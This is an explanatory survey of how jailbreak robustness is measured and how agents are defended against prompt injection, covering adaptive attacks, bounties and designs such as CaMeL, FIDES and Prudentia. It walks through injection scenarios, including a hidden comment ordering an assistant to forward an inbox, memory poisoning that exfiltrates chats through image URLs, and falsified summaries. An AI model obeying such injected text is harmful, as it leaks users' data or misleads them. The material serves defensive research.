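Closing accounts forces attackers to get new ones to keep trying, but it doesn't make each attempt less likely to work. How much this hinders them depends on how hard new accounts are to get and whether the operator can tell that several accounts belong to the same person. It achieves very little if accounts are free and anonymous, but if each one needs a verified identity, 50 may be more than most attackers can get.

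Stricter enforcement also affects innocent users. Suppose a service receives ten million harmless requests a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If a flag closes the account 5% of the time, that is 500 wrongful closures a day, and at 50% it is 5,000. A system can also prevent every jailbreak by refusing every request, so a claim of robustness should include the rates of false refusals and wrongful closures.

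The operator can also hide its response. Anthropic first planned to make Fable 5 less useful for developing competing AI models without telling users. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after a strongly negative reaction. Hiding the response deprives an attacker of feedback, as Facebook's layers of spam defence do, but honest users can't tell why they are getting worse answers.

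### When attempts are not independent

The 63% assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If that is wrong, the true figure can be higher or lower. As with the suffixes in SmoothLLM's guarantee, a low average may come from a few requests that always work and many that never do, and repeating a request that never works doesn't help the attacker. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a partly similar pattern. One attack on an undefended Llama model succeeded 49.9% of the time on a single attempt. If every request had that chance, the attack would have succeeded on 99.9% of them within ten attempts. It had succeeded on only 95.0% after 100 attempts, because some requests worked nearly every time and others only rarely.

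However, an attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

Even resending the same request can work. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, and none succeeded when the model answered each request once. When it answered each one 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting, the stricter judge counted at least one success for half of the requests. Some responses were incoherent or off topic, though, and more responses mean more judging errors as well as more real failures. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes would report at least one success in 100 harmless responses 63% of the time.

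*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) tries to measure this risk from the model's probabilities instead of from a few sampled responses. In one example, choosing the most likely next token at every step revealed no problem, but the other continuations the method examined had a 28% chance of reaching harmful content. The paper proposes reporting a curve that gives, for each attack budget, the highest probability of harmful content among the prompts the attacker has found within that budget. This is close to the form of claim that began this section, but it counts only continuations within the method's search limits.

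A simpler summary is the budget spent per success, which *TRACE* (2026) calculates as the average budget spent on a request divided by the success rate. At one attempt per request and a 0.1% success rate, that is 1,000 attempts per success, or about 51 accounts under the 5% closure rule. The average can hide a few requests that need only a small budget to break.

Comparisons between attacks need a shared budget too. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many evaluations let each attack keep its own search settings. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites requests with one that uses nested science fiction stories. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it had up to 25 responses per request and the story attack had one. When each attack had at most five responses and rewriting used a simpler search, the story attack led by 50 points.

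### Tasks that need many answers

The number of attempts needed for one success can understate an attacker's work, because a serious project may need answers to dozens of questions. If an attacker needs 20 forbidden answers and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the project takes 200 attempts on average. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work for most questions in a subject, because an attacker who finds one no longer has to start again for every question.

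Splitting a task into several questions can also help the attacker, because each question may look harmless. No single response is then a forbidden outcome, so a safeguard that examines one response at a time has nothing to block. A claim can cover this attacker only if $H$ refers to the finished task and the operator looks at a user's questions together. OpenAI says it improved the ability of Astra's safeguards to use context from several conversations, but an attacker can also spread the questions over several accounts or different companies' models.

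### A limit on unusual text

Some researchers have looked for a limit on the prompt that would still allow new wording. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, base theirs on how common the prompt's pairs of neighbouring tokens are. They counted pairs in a collection of about a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code, and used the counts to estimate the probability $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ that one token follows another. The perplexity of a stretch of $W$ tokens is

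$$\text{PPL} = \left( \prod_{n=2}^{W} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})} \right)^{1/(W-1)}$$

which is high when the text contains rare pairs. A prompt is within the threat model if every stretch of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276.

This limit is very lenient. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a model that assigned every token the same probability would give any text a perplexity of 32,000. The limit therefore excludes only text that is less likely under the pair counts than under uniform random guessing. It lets through about 99.9% of ordinary prompts but blocks most of the odd-looking suffixes produced by automated attacks that are not designed to satisfy it.

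Attacks that take account of the limit lose much less. The most successful one combines a fixed template with a random search for a suffix, and averaged 89% success across ten models without the limit. When Boreiko and colleagues restricted its search to common pairs, it still averaged 82% within the limit. The corresponding figures for GCG suffixes were 28% and 24%. PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary English, averaged 13% with or without the limit.

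An operator who runs the filter can enforce the limit, so unlike a norm ball, it doesn't rest on a guess about what attackers will choose to do. But most of what people would write by hand satisfies it, including role-play and polite rewording. It also applies only to a single message, sent to a model whose system prompt the attacker can't change. Within those bounds, the 82% is the measured success rate of one attack, and a better attack could succeed more often.

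### Random prompts and chosen prompts

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) regard isolated failures as inevitable and aim to bound how common they are. Lumos is a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts. For example, a researcher might build a network of related harmful questions and have the program turn random paths through it into conversations. The program draws prompts independently, counts how often the model behaves acceptably, and calculates a confidence interval for the true rate. In one such test, Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance, with 95% confidence, of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts.

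This kind of result is good evidence that a model is unsafe, but it is much harder to use as evidence that a model is safe. Suppose 1,000 random prompts produce no failures. We can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, because a model with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. But this also means that an attacker who drew 1,000 prompts from the same distribution would have a 95% chance of at least one success against such a model.

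To show that such an attacker has at most a 1% chance of success, the defender needs evidence that the failure rate is below about 0.001%, which takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. That many tests may be feasible, but attackers can choose their prompts, just as they can choose a starting image, and they can use prompts outside the distribution. The guarantee suits ordinary users better, since a distribution can describe their prompts fairly well.

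### Fixed sets of attacks

Standard benchmarks make systems comparable by testing them all with the same attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 264 harmful prompts in 11 categories, both unaltered and rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. Its main measure, the Resilience Gap, is the share of safe responses to the unaltered prompts minus the share of safe responses to the rewritten ones. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the average gap was 7.57 percentage points.

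The three smaller models (up to 31 billion parameters) had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged about zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without an attack. They may have recognised the style of a jailbreak and therefore refused, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten request. Maple and colleagues also found that their automated judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe, and that the error rate was still above their target.

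A small gap doesn't mean a system is safe, because a system that answers 40% of harmful requests with or without a jailbreak has a gap of zero. The average over attacks is also a poor measure of the risk from a determined attacker, who would use whichever technique works best on the chosen system. The benchmark leaves out longer conversations, systems that use tools, and attacks that adapt to the system's responses. It is most useful for comparing how well systems resist well-known techniques. Keeping the exact prompts secret makes it harder for developers to train on them.

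Testing with fixed attacks can greatly overstate robustness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence using four general methods: gradient-following, reinforcement learning, automated search, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

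Some of the defences added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some filtered inputs or outputs, and some relied on a secret check. Against one defence based on training, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The most resistant filter let through 71% of attacks. On a selection of defences and tasks that both the automated search and human participants attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case.

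The researchers deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences worked, not how much effort it took to break them. In some tests, the attack also had access to a filter's confidence score, which a customer may not be able to see. Most attackers also have far fewer resources than 500 people working together. The results therefore don't show how many real attackers each defence would stop. But they do show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks doesn't mean a near-zero chance of a jailbreak, which is a reason to prefer claims that state how much effort went into the attacks.

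### The price of a universal jailbreak

The research organisation FAR.AI measures that effort in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums. In July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations of these on each of four leading models, along with 500 combinations that experts had put together. The test questions covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the questions in at least one subject.

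| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Only a lower bound |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Only a lower bound |

Someone trying random combinations on Grok 4.5 would need about 16 attempts on average to find a universal jailbreak, but more than three quarters of the experts' combinations worked. The dollar figures are for random search, so they don't account for that expertise.

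The zeros are encouraging but limited evidence. If the 1,000 random combinations were typical of the whole pool, fewer than 0.3% of the pool is likely to work, but it contains more than 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands could still be working jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also excluded every method that adapts to the model's responses. *The Attacker Moves Second* used such methods to break most of the 12 defences it tested. Timm and colleagues describe passing their test as a minimum standard, not as proof of security. They also warn that an attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can switch to another company's model, so a single well-defended model may not do much to prevent the harm.

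### What laboratories claim

Developers' own claims rest mainly on expert testing and bounties, which pay outsiders who find a jailbreak. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 describes breaking its cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". SC Media reports the evidence for this claim. Participants in a public bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that worked for particular tasks, which Anthropic considered simpler and more dual-use. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. The company 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware from Opus 4.8 running behind Fable's safeguards, and failed.

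These figures are closer to a stated budget than most published success rates are. A thousand hours is about half a year of full-time work for one person. But 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours is one every 36 seconds, so many were presumably automated or small variations on each other, and we can't treat them all as independent tests. A criminal group or a government could also spend far more than 1,000 hours, and would have no reason to report what it found.

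OpenAI published a precise definition of success for one bounty. According to Developments Today's *A bug bounty aimed at biology risk* (2026), the company offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biology safety questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. The definition makes clear what a win, or the lack of one, would mean. But it excludes attackers who use a different prompt for each question or build up to the request over a long conversation, and the bounty covered only one product.

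OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of avoiding a refusal, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would do so is 59%. This estimate would overstate the risk if the same few prompts always work, or if classifiers outside the model catch what it fails to refuse. The refusal rate also doesn't measure whether the remaining answers would have helped anyone. OpenAI separately reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones, which makes it less likely that the improvement comes just from refusing more.

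### Jailbreaks outside the laboratory

People share jailbreaks on social media, forums and chat servers, and revise them when they stop working. Timm and colleagues took many of their techniques from these communities, but usually wrote new versions because they expected companies to have patched the exact prompts in circulation. There is much less evidence about how much harm such jailbreaks cause. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which lone attackers, terrorist groups and governments have misused AI models, but these don't establish that anyone needed a jailbreak, since the models may have answered without one.

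Even when a jailbreak claim is public, it can be hard to decide whether it counts. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that somebody claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards with a prompt shortly after its release, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. A precise definition of $H$, published before the release, would let outsiders judge such a dispute.

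## Prompt injection and limits on what injected text can cause

Someone attempting a jailbreak writes the whole prompt and wants forbidden text from the model. In a prompt injection, the attacker controls only part of what the model reads, and often wants the model to misuse somebody else's data or tools. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to send Bob a summary of a document. The document contains her sales figures and comments from outsiders, and one comment tells the assistant to forward her inbox to a stranger. The harm would be an email to the wrong address, and a short program can check the recipient before the email is sent, which is much easier than deciding whether a text is harmful.

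The defender can therefore leave the injected text unbounded and instead limit what it can cause. A proof that no comment can make the assistant email a stranger would cover every comment an outsider could write, so it would pass the containment test for that harm. Monotone malware detectors similarly allow the attacker to add any amount of padding.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to an earlier problem with databases. Websites used to paste visitors' text into database commands, so a visitor could type something that the database would execute. Developers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious text. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, and neither prompting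 nor training reliably makes it keep them apart, so the software around the model has to separate them.

### Why noninterference is too strict

Noninterference is the classical definition of a system that leaks nothing. Let $\text{Obs}(s, a)$ be everything an attacker can observe when the user's private data is $s$ and the attacker's text is $a$. The system satisfies noninterference if

$$\text{Obs}(s_1, a) = \text{Obs}(s_2, a) \quad \text{for all } s_1, s_2 \text{ and } a$$

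In other words, changing the private data never changes what the attacker sees.

Suppose the attacker can read whatever Bob receives, perhaps because Bob is the attacker. Alice's assistant then violates noninterference by sending him an honest summary, since the summary depends on her sales figures. The integrity version of noninterference requires that the attacker's text not affect what the system does. The assistant violates that too, because the outsiders' comments are part of the document and may belong in the summary. To satisfy both versions, it would have to send Bob a message that did not depend on the document.

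Declassification relaxes the rule by specifying what the system may release. For example, Alice's policy might let Bob learn the total of the sales figures but nothing else about them. (The counterpart for untrusted data is endorsement, a decision to treat it as trusted.) But somebody has to write such a policy for every task, and an instruction like "send Bob a summary" leaves unclear how much detail is acceptable.

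### Comparing the agent with itself

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses the task itself as the standard, which avoids the need to write a policy. The idea comes from research on attacks such as Spectre, which exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time. Dongol compares an agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor (a program that allows or denies each tool call) but whose model never obeys untrusted text.

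A system leaks a pair of secrets $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ if some attacker input makes its behaviour look different depending on which secret is the true one. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair,

$$\text{agent leaks } (\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \implies \text{reference leaks } (\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$$

Suppose an honest summary gives only the total of two sales figures. With the reference agent, Bob sees 300 whether the figures are 100 and 200 or 150 and 150, and he can't tell which. If an injected comment makes the real agent attach the full table, Bob can tell them apart, so the agent isn't relatively secure. If the comment only makes the agent send the summary twice, Bob learns nothing new. This doesn't violate relative security, even though Alice asked for one email.

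The reference may need a different attacker input to produce the same leak. For example, an assistant might send Alice's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The injection "send the calendar" is then harmless by this standard, because an honest meeting request would have obtained it too.

This leniency can go too far. Suppose a service tells anyone who guesses a four-digit PIN whether the guess is right. A user can tell any two PINs apart by guessing one, so the reference leaks every pair. An injection that reveals the whole PIN at once therefore counts as relatively secure, although an honest user might need thousands of guesses to find it. Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects this case. Neither version measures usefulness, so a monitor that blocks every call passes both.

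### What the proofs assume and which defences pass

Dongol's main theorem concerns a fence, which takes tools away from the agent. If the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call, and does so before the model sees any untrusted text, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. This is because the monitor silently denies each injected call, so the attacker sees only what the reference agent would have shown.

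The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent fixes its plan before it reads untrusted text, and a trusted program carries out the plan. This excludes the common design in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last.
- Every tool call and every read of untrusted text goes through the monitor, and the attacker can't see refusals or time the agent's steps.
- Each injection is a single tool call, and the moment at which the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets.
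- The attacker can't write to trusted sources. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders doesn't qualify as one.
- Tool calls return no data from outside, so a search engine run by the attacker is out of scope.
- A new session erases everything the model retains from untrusted text.

A fence that revoked all email would stop Alice's assistant from writing to Bob. If the system has a separate sending tool for each recipient, the monitor can revoke all but Bob's. The theorem then covers injections that try to email anyone else, but not those that send Bob something extra.

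Dongol also models a reported attack in which a user asked an agent to look at the open issues in a public code repository. One issue contained instructions to collect private data and publish it in a pull request (a proposed change that anyone can read). Revoking the pull-request tool before the agent reads the issues prevents the leak, but would also block a legitimate pull request if the task needed one.

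Dongol used the proof checker Isabelle to prove or refute relative security for 25 small example agents. Each example isolates a single mechanism, and none is a commercial product.

| Defence | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke tools before the first untrusted text | Secure | The monitor denies every injected call |
| Revoke tools after it | Leaks | An injected call can go out first |
| Allow one message, which the agent sends before reading | Secure against injected messages | Nothing remains of the allowance |
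| Allow one message, which the agent sends after reading | Leaks | The injected message can use the allowance |
| User approves the next message, whatever it says | Leaks | The injected message can use the approval |
| User approves the exact message | Secure unless the attacker can time messages | Only the approved text can go out |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | Leaks | The worst-case model ignores the marking |

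The last defence is secure if the model always respects the marking, but nobody can prove that of a real language model.

### CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, improves on a scheme that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In Willison's scheme, a privileged language model plans and can call tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined language model processes that text but has no tools.

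The scheme keeps injected text from adding steps to the plan, but an attacker can still corrupt the values the plan uses. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) recounts DeepMind's example, in which the quarantined model has to look up Bob's address in a file of meeting notes. A hidden instruction in the notes can make the model return the attacker's address instead, and the plan then sends the attacker the document meant for Bob.

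CaMeL adds a record of where each value came from. For Alice's request, it would work like this:

1. The privileged model sees only the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the document, asks the quarantined model for a summary, and emails the summary to Bob.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to every value, recording its source and who may read it. The summary inherits the document's tags.
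3. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy for email might say that the recipient must come from a trusted source.
4. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

The email goes out if Alice typed Bob's address herself, but if the address came from the document, the check fails and she has to approve the email.

Dongol tested simplified versions of both designs. Without tags, the quarantined model can copy Alice's private notes into a reply that the plan then sends. With tags, nothing the quarantined model does causes a leak, provided the attacker can't see what the monitor blocks. But in that example the legitimate reply also depends on the private notes, so the monitor blocks it too.

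Tags can also miss information that the plan reveals through its choices. Suppose the program sends Bob a 1 if the quarantined model answers yes and a 0 otherwise. Both numbers pass the check because they are public constants, but an injection can make the answer depend on a private note, and Bob can infer the answer from the number he receives. Dongol did not model CaMeL's strict mode, which also tags such choices. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two indirect leaks of this kind, one of which used program errors triggered by the attacker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose error handling and flexible types make it hard to prove where information can go.

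### FIDES labels what the planner has seen

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the planner look at tool results as it works but restricts what it can do after seeing untrusted ones. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Data that draws on several sources is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of the sources may read it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read a document but only Alice and Carol may read a calendar, a message that combines the two can't go to Bob.

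The conversation the planner sees has labels too. If an untrusted document entered it, everything the planner did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores such a document in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For Alice's request, the steps are:

1. The planner asks for the document and receives a name, such as document-1.
2. It asks a quarantined model to summarise document-1 and receives another name, summary-1.
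3. It requests an email to Bob with summary-1 as the body.
4. The policy engine checks the labels. The planner chose the tool and the recipient without seeing untrusted text, so the email can go out even though its body is untrusted.

The planner may read a variable's contents, but its conversation then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks consequential actions. As a compromise, the planner can get a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model. A policy may let the planner act on this answer because the attacker controls only one bit of the planner's input.

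FIDES aims for a weaker guarantee than noninterference. It controls where data goes directly, but doesn't stop an attacker from inferring information from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing this too would roughly require banning any action with public effects once the agent had used a tool that can read private data.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a Slack chat service, a travel agency and a bank. It plants injections in the data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the language model GPT-4o. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES without its policy checks carried out 21, because the planner sometimes opened a variable and followed the injected instructions in it. With the checks, it carried out none.

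These counts leave out cases where the researchers thought AgentDojo had scored an attack wrongly, or where the injection changed only text. The zero therefore means no attack broke the policy, though the injections may still have had some effect.

How much the rules reduce task completion depends on the model and on how well the planner takes the rules into account. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES in which the planner is given the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. The table shows their results for GPT-5 with no attack under way. All four agents ask the user before taking an action that the rules don't allow automatically, and the ordinary agent asks before every consequential action.

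| Agent | Tasks completed, with approvals | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary, with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

The test assumed that users approve every honest request, so an ordinary agent that never asked would also complete 72.3% of the tasks, but with no protection. Prudentia completed about as many without asking for approval. With the older GPT-4o, it completed only 42.5%, which means much of the improvement comes from the stronger model. In the GPT-4o tests, Prudentia also cost 4 to 10 times as much per task as the ordinary agent with labels, though never more than about six cents.

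Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, injections diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model. In one set of Reddit tasks, Prudentia completed 58.3%, compared with 25.0% for the ordinary agent, which the injected instructions often confused. But the tasks were to comment or upvote, which an agent can do without reading any untrusted text.

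### A false summary for Bob

Suppose the document says that a project is three months late, but an attacker has hidden a comment in it instructing the quarantined model to write that the project is on schedule. The plan still runs as Alice intended, and the labels pass every check. The attacker can't change the recipient, so the email goes to Bob, but its false summary leads him to believe the project is on schedule.

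*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes injections aimed at an agent's control flow, which give it a different task, from those aimed at its data flow, which feed it false content while it does the right task. CaMeL and FIDES give much stronger protection against the first kind. CaMeL's developers say they don't try to prevent misleading text. Relative security doesn't cover misleading text either, because no secret leaks. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. They note that a stricter policy could require the body of a message to be trusted, but this would block every summary of an untrusted document.

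The guarantee is still valuable if the worst outcome is an email to the wrong person, but much less so if Bob relies on the summary for the amount of an invoice he is about to pay. Asking the quarantined model for a single number or a yes-or-no answer limits what an attacker can say, but one false number may be enough for the attack to succeed.

### Mistaken labels and tired users

Every check depends on correct data labels and a sensible policy. If Alice pastes a stranger's text into her request, the system treats that text as her own instruction. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted.

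A reported attack on ChatGPT shows how a source can be mislabelled. A web page or document made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory, which it loaded into every later conversation. The instruction made later answers include an image whose web address contained the user's messages, and fetching the image sent them to the attacker. In Dongol's model of this attack, a fence fails if it treats the memory as trusted but succeeds if loading the memory revokes the image tool, as reading a web page does.

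When a check fails, the usual remedy is to ask the user, but people who see many requests start approving them without reading them. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack while tired from jet lag. With GPT-5, the ordinary agent needed about three approvals for every four completed tasks, and Prudentia needed one for about every 11 tasks. Users probably read requests more carefully when they seldom see them, but Kolluri and colleagues did not test this and assumed that users would reject every malicious call.

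Prudentia partly achieves this by asking the user to endorse data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten things to do, Alice can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. This saves effort, but her endorsement also covers anything she overlooked, so the agent may carry out a hidden eleventh instruction without asking her again.

### When the plan depends on untrusted text

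Costa and colleagues call a task data dependent if the request doesn't determine every step in advance. Alice's request to send a summary does, but an agent told to "pay the bill in this file" has to read the file to find out whom to pay. Data-dependent tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. FIDES blocks many of the banking tasks by design, because a policy that let a file trigger a payment would also let a forged file trigger one.

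All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026) require the agent to change its plan as it goes and to follow helpful instructions from third parties. Most defences tested either failed to stop attacks or blocked too much legitimate work. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defences with generated injections, reports that CaMeL completed no tasks and let through no attacks with any model. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own tests on these tasks because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies written for each setting.

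Some tasks that seem to need constant observation can be done with a fixed plan that covers enough possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a program with branches for what the screen might show. These programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks. The agents completed 65% to 68% of one set of 60 tasks at least once in five attempts. The attacker can't add a branch, but what appears on the screen still determines which branch the program follows.

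### Attacks that adapt to the monitor

Out-of-band defences like CaMeL and FIDES enforce rules outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the evidence for them comes mostly from fixed sets of attacks, as it did for the model-level defences that adaptive attacks later broke. In June 2026 they reported an adaptive test of Progent, an out-of-band defence that checks each tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task, so the team designed injections to make the malicious action look harmless to that model.

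| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, which is encouraging but limited evidence. The researchers, who work for a company that builds this kind of security tool, tried one handwritten attack on a small model with 7 billion parameters. They suspect that making the instruction look harmless also made the agent less likely to follow it, and they say a stronger attack might succeed.

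The test also provides little evidence about CaMeL or FIDES, where no language model decides what the rules allow. If the labels and policies are right and the software works as designed, no wording can get a forbidden call past the check. An adaptive attacker would do better to look for a wrong label, an allowed action that causes harm, or a user who approves too readily.

Testers can also check a monitor without searching for persuasive injections. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already obeyed, and tests whether the surrounding software stops it. A monitor that passes doesn't depend on the model resisting those attacks, but the test covers only the calls the testers included.

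### Detectors and trained models

A company can add a detector to an existing agent, or switch to a model trained to ignore injected instructions, without redesigning the agent. CaMeL requires rebuilding the agent and FIDES requires a new planner, though Progent can run as a separate layer in front of the tools. Detectors and training also work when the plan depends on untrusted text, a case in which the stricter designs lose most of their usefulness.

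Training a model to resist prompt injection can make successful attacks rare. *Bounded Agents* cites a competition with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. But an attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in coding tasks. An adaptive attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. Training also doesn't limit what the agent can do once it obeys an injected instruction.

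The two approaches work well together because they fail in different ways. A fixed check on the recipient still works even if the model follows the hidden comment. A well-trained quarantined model or a good detector may keep the comment from changing Bob's summary, which the check can't do.
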